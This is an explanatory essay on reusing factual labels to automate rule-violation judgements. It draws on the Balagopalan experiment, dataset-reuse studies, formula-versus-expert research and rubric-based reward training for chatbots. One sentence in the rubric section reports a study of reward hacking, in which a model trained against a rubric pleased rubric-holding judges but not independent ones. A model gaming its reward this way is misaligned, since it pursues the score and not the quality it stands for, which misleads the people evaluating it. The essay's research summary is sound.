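# Reusing Labelled Datasets for a Different Judgement: Factual Labels, Rule Violations and the Context of Deployment

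## How labelled data are collected, reused and turned into judgements

A labelled dataset is a collection of items, such as photographs or online comments, with people's answers to a question about each one. Developers use these datasets to train software to give the same kind of answer about new items. Collecting the answers costs money, so teams often reuse a dataset that someone else collected for another purpose. This becomes a problem when people were asked only to describe what a picture shows, but a model trained on their answers is used to judge whether somebody has broken a rule.

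### Labels, annotators and classifiers

An annotator is a person who supplies an answer, called a label, which can be a word, a number or a yes or no. Many annotators work through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a requester posts small tasks and pays for each one.

A supervised classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. During training, an algorithm compares the program's output for each item with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The trained program then gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a cutoff above which the score counts as a yes. The program is given no definition of the category beyond the labelled examples, so it learns to make whatever judgement the annotators made.

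When annotators disagree, the developer has to decide how to turn their answers into a training target. Suppose 20 people look at a photograph of breaded chicken that might have been baked, and 12 call it fried. A majority vote records "fried" and discards the other eight answers. Averaging gives 0.6, which preserves the disagreement, but the developer must eventually decide what share counts as a yes. The developer can also keep the answers separate and train on all 20, so that the same photograph appears 12 times as fried and eight times as not fried. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, an experiment published in *Science Advances*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) averaged 20 answers per item to compare groups of annotators, and kept the answers separate to train their models. They point out that many large datasets don't allow this choice because they have only a handful of labels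 per item.

### One meal, two questions

A developer who wants a classifier to enforce a school's rule against serving fried food can collect descriptive or normative labels. To get descriptive labels, the developer shows annotators a photograph of a lunch and asks "Is this meal fried?", without mentioning the school or its rule. Annotators give normative labels when they are also shown the rule and asked "Does this meal break it?" "Normative" means only that the question concerns compliance with a stated rule, which the annotators need not think is a good one.

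A developer who has only descriptive labels can still derive verdicts from them. If a rule forbids only fried food, for example, a computer can mark every meal labelled "fried" as a violation. The result is a constructed judgement, because the verdict is derived from the answer to a different question and nobody decided that the meal broke the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues found that their annotators reported forbidden features more often than they reported violations. They write that logic would lead one to expect the same result either way, and anyone who thinks a meal is fried does seem committed to thinking it forbidden.

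The descriptive-normative gap is the difference between the two shares. If 12 of 20 annotators say the chicken is fried, and 9 of another 20 say it breaks the rule, the gap for that photograph is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage points. With a cutoff at one half, the constructed judgement is "violation" and the direct one is "no violation".

Real rules tend to have more than one condition, so it also matters whether the rule is applied before or after the annotators' answers are combined. In the experiment's school meal code, a meal failed if it had a high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. Suppose one annotator ticks only the sugar, a second only the frying and a third only the missing vegetables. If the rule is applied to each person's answers, all three imply a violation. If a majority vote is taken on each feature first,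 the meal passes, because each feature has only one vote out of three. Balagopalan and colleagues applied the rule to each person's answers. A team that downloads a dataset with one settled answer per feature cannot do the same, because the individual answers are gone.

### How a dataset changes hands

Suppose a university group collects 50,000 photographs of meals for a food diary app. Annotators mark each meal as fried or not and sweet or not, and the group publishes the labelled photographs with a paper. A software company downloads them to build an automated lunch inspector that it can sell to schools. Its engineers merge "fried" and "sweet" into a single column headed "violation", train a classifier on most of the photographs and test it on the rest. A school district buys the classifier and points a camera at the canteen counter. Caterers lose their contracts if the classifier flags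 their trays too often.

By then, nobody involved has seen the whole process. The annotators were never told about a rule, and the company never spoke to them. The district has a product that outputs "violation" with, say, 94% accuracy, but the engineers measured that accuracy on held-back photographs whose "violation" labels came from the same merged column. The figure therefore reflects how well the model predicts constructed judgements. No one has checked how often a person applying the rule would agree with the model.

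A team that reuses labels is bound by the question the original annotators were asked, but it can choose its own question if it reuses only the recordings or images and collects new labels. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of First Impressions V2, whose makers kept an existing set of audio-visual recordings and added new labels, including an "interview" variable. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise took most of their meal photographs from public food collections and paid annotators to answer new questions about them.

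People who publish a dataset have little control over how others reuse it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field handles datasets, describes DukeMTMC, which contains footage from eight surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus. The dataset went offline in June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*, but copies and derivative versions stayed available for download, and researchers kept using them in publications.

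### How common reuse is, and why

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how often machine-learning researchers use datasets made for other tasks. They grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers and datasets, into 133 tasks, such as image generation. For each task they computed an adoption proportion: the number of papers using datasets made for other tasks, divided by that number plus the number of papers using datasets made for the task itself. They also computed what share of the distinct datasets used in each task originated there. The medians were as follows.

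| Field | Use of datasets made for other tasks | Share of distinct datasets made for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology (general techniques, such as transfer learning) | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing (work on text) | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most communities had created many datasets of their own but used borrowed ones more often. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of its papers evaluating models on datasets developed for that task.

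Later papers report these figures a little less precisely. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) state that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers come from other domains. The original figure is a median across computer vision tasks and is not restricted to prominent papers. It also counts datasets borrowed from other tasks, which need not be in other domains. For example, a dataset made for recognising objects counts as borrowed when it is used for generating images. Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, a later summary of the same work, puts borrowing at 53% on average.

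More importantly, none of these percentages separately measures how often descriptive labels are reused to make judgements. Koch and colleagues counted every change of task, and their data did not distinguish datasets that had gained new annotations from those reused unchanged. They say that borrowing is not inherently a problem, and they did not test whether it had done any harm. They also studied research papers, not products in use. I think the study is good evidence that repurposing is common, but it doesn't show how often repurposed datasets are used to judge people.

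Newer counts from two narrower fields also suggest that dataset reuse is common. In learning analytics, which studies data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of 172 open datasets (67.4%) came from an earlier publication. In neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on nervous systems, *LAND* (2026) counted roughly 14 datasets cited for each new one released. Both figures include reuse for the original purpose.

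Cost is a large part of why researchers reuse labelled datasets. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch said that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and that few institutions even possess certain kinds of data, such as recordings from self-driving cars. For a smaller job, Balagopalan and colleagues paid $5,944 for labels on 2,000 meal photographs. Reuse also saves time, since a published dataset is ready to use the same day.

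Researchers also reuse datasets so that their results can be compared. They show progress on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring, and a new method's score means little unless older methods have scores on the same data. Koch also described a social reason for reuse. A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still choose a famous one because its wide recognition gives the paper legitimacy.

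### The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset

Data can end up far from where they began. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces one small medical table to the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, home of the Akimel O'odham, whom outsiders named Pima. In 1965 the US National Institutes of Health began a study of diabetes there, asking every resident aged five or over to take part and examining participants about every two years. In 1988 researchers at the Institutes and Johns Hopkins University used records of 768 women from that study to test how well ADAP, an early neural network, could forecast diabetes. They trained it on 576 cases and tested it on the other 192.

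Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins donated the table in 1990 to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The accompanying description is the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990). It counts a woman as positive if her blood glucose reached 200 milligrams per decilitre two hours after a test dose of sugar at any survey examination, or if routine medical care had found diabetes. By this definition, 268 of the 768 women were positive.

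After that, anyone could use the table for any purpose. David Aha, who had set up the repository with other graduate students, told Radin that the table's appeal lay in its manageable size and simple layout. Researchers used it to refine algorithms that had nothing to do with diabetes, including some for predicting manhole fires. Paullada and colleagues say it has been used thousands of times as a "toy" classification problem. Page views at the repository rose from about 90,000 in 2015 to nearly 260,000 in March 2017.

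Copies of the dataset did not always come with what was known about it. The 1990 description lists no missing values, yet *PimaIndiansDiabetes*, the documentation for a version in the statistical language R, points to blood pressures and body mass indexes of zero, which are physically impossible. According to *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, studies using the data often overlooked how much the prevalence of diabetes differs between populations, and the consequences of applying an algorithm trained on one population to another. The R documentation also notes that the table seems to have disappeared from the Irvine repository, but *A Unified Three-Stage Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Detection, Subtype Discrimination* (2026) still uses it as the reference point for comparison with earlier work.

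Later users repurposed the Pima table without turning its factual labels into judgements. The labels rest on a medical diagnosis, and many of these users mainly wanted numbers to practise on.

### Suspected cases, and three views of the remedy

There is less evidence that developers go all the way from factual labels to verdicts on people's conduct. Balagopalan and colleagues name three cases in which they think developers did so. The first is software that checks clothing against a construction site's dress code, where the factual question might be whether a worker is wearing a helmet and the verdict that the worker has broken the code. The second is the enforcement of rules against toxic content online, for which they cite Perspective API, a service that scores comments. The third is software that proctors online exams.

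Developers of automated decision systems seldom disclose how they collected their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues "strongly suspect" that systems that apply rules are usually trained on factual labels alone, and that these labels routinely come from an earlier project, but they say the lack of information makes this difficult to prove. They also concede that there is no public example of normative judgements being automated from factual labels alone. The three cases are therefore places where the practice plausibly occurs, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how common it is.

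There are three main competing views on what a careful team should do, though a team could combine them to some extent. The first is that factual labels are reusable, so a team should ask annotators only what is in the picture and apply the rule afterwards, in logic that anyone can inspect and change. The second is that developers must collect labels in the setting where the model will be used, with the rule in front of the annotators, because answers to a factual question cannot reliably replace a verdict. The third is that whoever publishes a dataset should document what annotators saw and what question they answered, for instance in a datasheet (a structured account of how and why people made the dataset), so that the next team can tell whether the labels suit its purpose.

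## The case for labelling facts once and applying the rule afterwards

Factual labels can be reused when a rule changes. Suppose a school district has 2,000 lunch photographs, and annotators have marked each one for high sugar, frying and missing vegetables. The district's rule forbids all three until January, when the district drops the sugar limit. With factual labels, an engineer deletes one condition in the code and recomputes every verdict that afternoon. With normative labels, the district has to pay annotators again, because a label that reads "violation" doesn't record which fault the annotator saw. A neighbouring district that forbids only frying could use the same factual labels without paying for new ones.

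Separating the two steps also makes verdicts easier to contest. A caterer whose tray fails can learn that it failed because of sugar, look at the photograph and object. Balagopalan and colleagues, who argue against this approach, grant that it looks reasonable and that sound legal decisions rest on such reasons. In their example, an online platform that removes a post can point to a dehumanising remark about a religious group, which its code of conduct prohibits.

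Factual questions may also reduce the influence of prejudice about who deserves punishment. An annotator who dislikes a pupil can act on that dislike more easily when deciding whether she broke the dress code than when estimating the length of her skirt, although "short" is vague enough to allow some bias. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that a "just the facts" approach is tempting where human judges are biased, but reply that factual predictions can be biased too. They add that factual labels produced harsher verdicts even on meals and dogs, where prejudice against protected groups plays little part. This is good evidence that prejudice did not cause the difference they measured, but it does not show whether factual questions reduce the influence of prejudice where annotators have some.

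### Formulas against expert judgement

The best evidence for separating facts from verdicts comes from psychology, where researchers have spent about a century comparing two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In mechanical combination, a formula or fixed rule is applied the same way every time. In holistic combination, also called clinical, an expert judges the facts as a whole.

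Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

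Paul Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 such comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, on topics from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. The formula was ahead in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were ahead in 8. A method counted as ahead if its lead was at least as large as the difference between being right 60% and 50% of the time. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

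In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured each method by the correlation between its predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Expert judgement |
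| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strictest estimate allows for the accuracy a formula loses when a team fits its weights on one group of people and reuses them on another. On this estimate, the formula has no advantage for advancement or for the academic outcomes other than grades. The job training row is based on only 188 people. But the formula's advantage for job performance is large on every estimate, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations involved.

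Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely cause is inconsistency. People gather information well, but they give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for the next. Earlier research found that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements predicts better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's average weights every time. If they are right, people should supply the facts and a formula should combine them. A team does this when it reuses factual labels and applies the rule afterwards.

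This approach can work even when the factual labels are imprecise. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the researcher combined ratings on 30 variables, many of which Grove and Meehl describe as vague and impressionistic. The weighted total was correct for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' overall forecasts. That is encouraging for a label such as "a significant amount of fried food", which also takes some judgement.

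However, these studies score judgements against later outcomes, such as grades or a failed parole, and not against other people's verdicts. Some of the outcomes in the hiring studies are supervisors' ratings, which involve opinion, but the supervisors were rating work done after the prediction. A school lunch has no later outcome that would settle whether it broke the rule. If the correct verdict is whatever follows logically from the facts, the formula is right by definition, but if it is what a person applying the rule would decide, these studies have not measured how close a formula comes. The researchers also gave the expert the same facts as the formula, or extra ones, so they couldn't have detected whether people report facts differently when they know what the facts will be used to decide.

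### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

AI developers have adopted the same division of labour for training chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. Developers then refine its behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In the early 2020s the rewards came mostly from human annotators' ratings or rankings of whole replies.

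In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described an alternative they had built at OpenAI. They warned that annotators with incomplete instructions may fall back on personal biases. For instance, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing this often means collecting labels again.

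Their method starts from propositions, which are small yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and a reply with forbidden content ranks last. An algorithm chooses a weight for each proposition so that the total rewards follow this ranking. In symbols, a reply's total reward is

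R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R is an existing score for helpfulness, each φ is a number that the grader's answers supply, usually the probability of one proposition, and each w is its weight. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions, and fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When the policy changes, the team can edit the rules and refit.

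In tests with human evaluators, the model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided refusing safe requests in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. Mu and colleagues combined each pair into an F1 score, an average that drops sharply if either value is low, and got 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. A model with no safety training data scored 95.8, so the improvement from rule-based rewards was modest. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separating facts from verdicts, because the human ratings had other problems. They contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had to repair the data before making the comparison.

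Mu and colleagues say that their method suits behaviour that divides into explicit, easily judged propositions, and that the quality of an essay would be harder to handle. Another important difference from reusing old labels is that the rule was already known when the factual questions were answered, even though facts and verdicts were separate steps. The grader's instructions included descriptions of the policy, and the researchers running the project labelled the 518 replies themselves.

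### Grading by rubric

By 2025 researchers were using the same design well beyond safety, under the name of rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, and had another model check replies against them. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

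As an example with their weights, suppose that somebody who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Mentions paracetamol as a possible alternative | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
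| Avoids telling the user to stop the blood thinner | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reply scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. If the developer later decides that the advice about a pharmacist is essential, its weight rises to 1.0 and the reward falls to 2.2 out of 3.2, or 0.69, without anyone rereading the reply.

More recent systems vary this method. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a weighted sum for the desirable criteria but treats a pitfall as a veto, so a reply that told the user to stop the blood thinner would lose all its credit. The school meal rule works the same way, since one forbidden feature is enough for a violation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), ordinary code checks the criteria that have a known answer, and a language model handles only the less clear-cut ones.

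The results of Gunjal and colleagues partly support separating facts from verdicts. Their best rubric method beat training on a single 1-to-10 score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. But that method gave the judging model the whole rubric and let it choose an overall score. The fixed weighted sum did worse, the opposite of what the studies of hiring and parole suggest. This may be because the researchers set the weights by hand, since Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas such as multiple regression, which fits its weights to data, did best. Using a generic list of criteria for every question also did worse than writing criteria for each one, which is evidence against writing factual questions once and using them everywhere.

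Automated judges match human raters well on some tasks and poorly on others. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student responses to eight tasks, found that replacing one human rater with a language model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The human raters scored only single criteria, and their total scores were built from those ratings, so the study can't be used to check whether the total matches a person's overall judgement. That comparison is the one that matters for constructed judgements.

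Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models and two cheaper classifiers with human labels on 5,003 judgements. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical chats, the automated judges agreed with the human label 70% to 81% of the time. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. On six of those seven, the three language models and one of the classifiers gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria omit, or the judges may have read the criteria too literally, but Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't distinguish these explanations from several others.

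Clearer wording doesn't necessarily close this gap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) rising by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

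A total can mislead even when each criterion is sensible. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 24 AI essays and six essays by Korean students. The AI essays earned more points for formal features and organisation, which gave them the higher total, but the students did best or tied for best on creativity and natural phrasing. The readers agreed only weakly on those two qualities. Training against a rubric can have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

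Automated judging also changes the cost argument. The cheapest judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested judged all nine of their datasets for about 6 cents, and the most expensive of the three language models in their main runs cost about $20. If a model can answer a new factual question about thousands of texts for that price, a team has less reason to settle for labels that answer someone else's question.

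### The hidden assumption, and the arithmetic of "any of three"

The case for reusing factual labels rests on the assumption, seldom stated by those who reuse them, that an annotator would give the same factual answer whether or not a verdict depends on it. If 60% of people call a piece of chicken fried when labelling photographs for a food diary, then 60% must also call it fried when a caterer could lose a contract over it. Neither the studies of hiring and parole nor the work on rubrics tested this assumption.

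Balagopalan and colleagues found extra violations in constructed judgements, which suggests that the assumption is false. But some over-flagging would occur even if it were true, because one factual label applied by mistake can trigger an "any of three" rule.

Suppose a lunch has none of the three forbidden features, and an annotator wrongly marks each feature as present 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all three right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%. The other 14.3% or so of such lunches get at least one false mark and are wrongly counted as violations. With five forbidden features the figure is 22.6%, and with ten it is 40.1%.

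Missing a feature does less damage than marking one falsely. Suppose the annotator also misses a feature that is present 5% of the time. A lunch whose only fault is sugar then passes only if the annotator misses the sugar and makes no false mark on the other two features, which happens 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5%, of the time. So with equal error rates on the facts, the verdict is about three times as likely to be wrong for the lunch with no faults as for the sugary one. The formulas in the hiring studies were less prone to this problem because they were almost all weighted or unweighted sums. A single false mark decides the verdict under "any of three", but in a sum it shifts the total only a little and another mistake may cancel it.

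The 14.3% figure depends on the mistakes being independent. It would be 5% if all three false marks always fell on the same lunches, and 15% if they never coincided. If 20 people each make independent slips 5% of the time, a majority vote on each feature will almost never be wrong, so a team can remove this kind of error by voting before it applies the rule. Voting doesn't help with a mistake that most annotators share. Some evidence suggests that judges differ by habit as well as by chance. *Autorubric* (2026) reports 600 disagreements between two AI judges over whether a reply met a criterion, and the same judge said yes in 75% of them.

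Because Balagopalan and colleagues didn't take a vote on each fact before applying the rule, independent slips could have inflated their count of violations. Suppose people wrongly flag 5% of innocent lunches when they judge the rule directly, and make mistakes at the same rate on each of three facts. Combining the facts would then flag 14.3% of innocent lunches. That gap of 9.3 percentage points is comparable to the average gaps they measured (below 8 points in two settings and 15 to 20 in the other two). But this explanation works only if the people who saw the rule didn't accumulate mistakes in the same way. If they checked sugar, frying and vegetables in turn, with the same 5% error rate on each, they would also flag 14.3% of innocent lunches, and there would be no gap.

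Combining features also cannot explain a difference on a single feature. The four rules in the experiment had 12 features, and annotators marked 11 of them as present more often when they hadn't seen the rule. An "any of three" rule can magnify such a difference but not create it. If annotators wrongly mark each feature 5% of the time without the rule and 3% of the time with it, they wrongly flag 14.3% and 8.7% of acceptable lunches, so a two-point difference per feature becomes a difference of more than five points in the verdict.

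The comparison of single features is imperfect because people who saw the rule ticked features as reasons for their verdict, and somebody who had just answered "no violation" had little cause to tick any. If the rule had only one condition, people would have no features to combine and no reasons to tick. One group would answer "Is this meal fried?" and the other would answer "Does this meal break the rule against fried food?"

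## The case for labelling in the setting where the model will judge

The experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues provides the main evidence for the view that a team should collect labels in the setting where its model will judge. Their design was close to that one-condition test, except that every rule had three conditions. *Study*, Zewe's MIT News account of the work, explains that the researchers found the effect while collecting data for a different project, on how a model can justify its predictions. They noticed that people sometimes answered factual questions and rule questions about the same data differently, and set up an experiment to measure the difference.

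### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote a code for each of four settings, drawing on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An item broke the code if it had any of three features.

| Setting | Items | Features that break the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | Photographs of people in various outfits, with faces blurred | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
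| Meal | Photographs of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs, for an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Reader comments from news sites | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or a similar characteristic; threats; obscene language |

They wanted facts that a model might plausibly learn to recognise, so they left out anything that required specialist knowledge or guesses about a person's intentions. For example, the meal code mentions sugar but not allergens, and the dress code doesn't mention "sexually provocative" clothes. But they kept features that people could reasonably disagree about, such as whether a dog is large.

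The descriptive group's introduction began "We would like you to identify some attributes of", followed by the kind of item. People in this group then answered yes or no for each of the three features. They saw no code and didn't know that their answers would lead to a verdict. If a person said yes to any feature, Balagopalan and colleagues counted that as one vote for "violation".

People in the normative group read the code first. They said whether the item broke it, and then marked which of the three features justified their answer.

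This procedure partly answers the objection that a "violation" label is useless once the rule changes. The annotators' reasons show whether they objected to the sugar or the frying, so a school that drops its sugar limit could recompute some verdicts. But those verdicts would again be constructed judgements, and an annotator who has already failed a lunch for sugar may not check carefully whether it is also fried.

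Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people answered each question about each item, which gave 40,000 verdicts per group in every setting. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk between May 2020 and July 2022. All lived in the United States or Canada, and other requesters had approved more than 98% of their earlier work. The total includes a third group, whom the researchers gave some extra background for the factual questions to test one explanation for the difference. The group sizes add up to 3,929, presumably because some people worked in more than one setting, though nobody could join two groups within a setting.

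The researchers released batches of jobs for one group after another, as dataset makers usually do on such sites, rather than assigning people to groups at random. They blocked anyone who had already worked on the same setting. The groups could therefore have differed in other ways, although the effect remained in a check using the demographic information that some participants gave.

### How far the answers differed

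The descriptive group's answers implied more violations in all four settings. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and below 8 points for clothing and comments.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report a mean absolute difference of about 10% for clothing and comments and 20% for meals and dogs. They averaged the size of the gap for each item, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, so an item that the normative group judged more harshly adds to the total instead of offsetting another item.

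This measure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it also counts differences that arise by chance. Suppose that half of all people would call an outfit a violation whichever question they answered. Two random groups of 20 would still differ by 12.5 points on average. If only one person in ten would call it a violation, the groups would differ by about 7 points. Chance alone could therefore produce roughly the 10% absolute difference found for clothing and comments. The ordinary average is better evidence, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over 2,000 items. It suggests a large effect for meals and dogs and a modest one for clothing and comments, though in every setting the probability of such a consistent difference arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

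The researchers then tested each item separately with Boschloo's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothing and dogs in between. Among contested items, where at least 20% of the descriptive answers disagreed with the rest, the highest share was 63.3%, again for meals.

With only 20 answers on each side, this test can miss quite large differences. Near the middle of the scale, a gap is significant only if it is at least about seven people, such as 14 votes for "violation" against 7. A lunch with 12 votes against 8 wouldn't count as significantly different, even if a survey of thousands would show the same gap. The figure for meals therefore probably underestimates how many items the question affects.

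The figure for comments is weaker evidence. A test at the usual 5% level can give a false positive on up to 5% of items where no difference exists, so chance could account for all of the 3.5%. Contested comments were also no more likely to differ than the others, since the share was 4.9% among uncontested comments and must therefore have been below 3.5% among contested ones. Unlike the labels for meals, the labels for comments don't support the warning in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* that AI trained on factual data will deviate considerably from human expectations in contentious cases.

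### Two versions of the same model

The researchers next measured how much the difference matters to a trained classifier. They used about 60% of the items in each setting for training, 10% for tuning and 30% for the final test. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network published in 2016, on the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, on the comments. Each model learned to predict the verdict and the three features together.

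They trained one version of each model on constructed judgements and the other on normative labels, then tested both on normative labels for items that neither had seen. A model scored well if it agreed with people who had the code in front of them. This favours the version trained on such people's labels. It also assumes that their verdicts are the right target, which a defender of factual labels could dispute.

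In all four settings, the version trained on factual labels was less accurate and more often called acceptable items violations. The differences were larger on items on which the people judging the rule disagreed. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and for some models the loss of accuracy was not significant in a test that paired the runs.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or removing 50% to 95% of the data used for training and for choosing settings. A team that already has factual labels for thousands of meals might therefore do better with a much smaller set labelled for the judgement the model will make.

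The researchers also compared better labels with a bigger model. Replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT while keeping the factual labels raised accuracy on comments by 2.12 percentage points. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.54 points. On contested comments, the gains were 0.96 and 6.42 points respectively. But the gain from normative labels was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests they ran, and which of the two models did better depended on the random values used to start training. The comparison suggests that labels deserve at least as much attention as model size, but it is too noisy to show that they matter more.

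A preliminary check on comments suggests that training can enlarge the gap. The predicted violation rates of the two versions differed by 13.48 points on comments that mentioned men and by 14.55 points on comments that mentioned women, while the labels differed by less than 8 points on average across all comments. The cutoff of one half could explain this, because if many comments score just below it, a small rise in every score pushes many of them above it.

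### Why more factual labels don't close the gap

For an item *x*, such as a photograph of a lunch, let d(x) be the share of people whose factual answers imply a violation, and n(x) the share who say it breaks the rule. The descriptive-normative gap for *x* is d(x) − n(x).

Training moves a model's score towards the share of yes labels among items that look alike to it. Suppose that 60% of the labels on a certain kind of lunch are "violation", which the computer stores as 1, and the rest are "no violation", stored as 0. If the model gives all these lunches the score f, its average squared error is

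0.6(1 − f)² + 0.4f²

and this is smallest when f is 0.6. Balagopalan and colleagues trained their models with cross-entropy, a different penalty that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. As *An Uncertainty Framework for Classification* (2013) explains, minimising it also brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the target probabilities. So a flexible enough model with enough constructed judgements to learn from will end up with scores close to d(x).

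Now suppose that the school tests this model against people who apply the rule. A randomly chosen person says "violation" with probability n, so the expected squared error of a score f on this lunch is

n(1 − f)² + (1 − n)f² = n(1 − n) + (f − n)²

Multiplying out both sides gives n − 2nf + f², which confirms that they are equal. The term n(1 − n) comes from disagreement among the people themselves, and no model can remove it. The term (f − n)² is zero only if the model's score equals n. A model that has learned from factual labels has a score of about d, so its extra error, averaged over all items, is

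average of (d(x) − n(x))²

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this expression. Additional factual labels bring the model closer to d(x), which is the answer to a different question. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) uses an expression of the same form, apart from a factor of one half, for models that apply what they have learned to a new task.

For a lunch with d = 0.6 and n = 0.4, a model that outputs 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the minimum. A model that outputs 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the gap between d and n.

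This raises squared error by only a sixth, but the school wants a yes or a no. With a cutoff at one half, a score of 0.6 becomes "violation", which 60% of the people who know the rule disagree with, whereas a score of 0.4 becomes "no violation", which only 40% disagree with. If d were 0.9 and n were 0.7, the gap and the extra squared error would be the same, but both models would give the same verdict. The practical damage therefore depends on how many items have d and n on opposite sides of the cutoff, as well as on the size of the gap.

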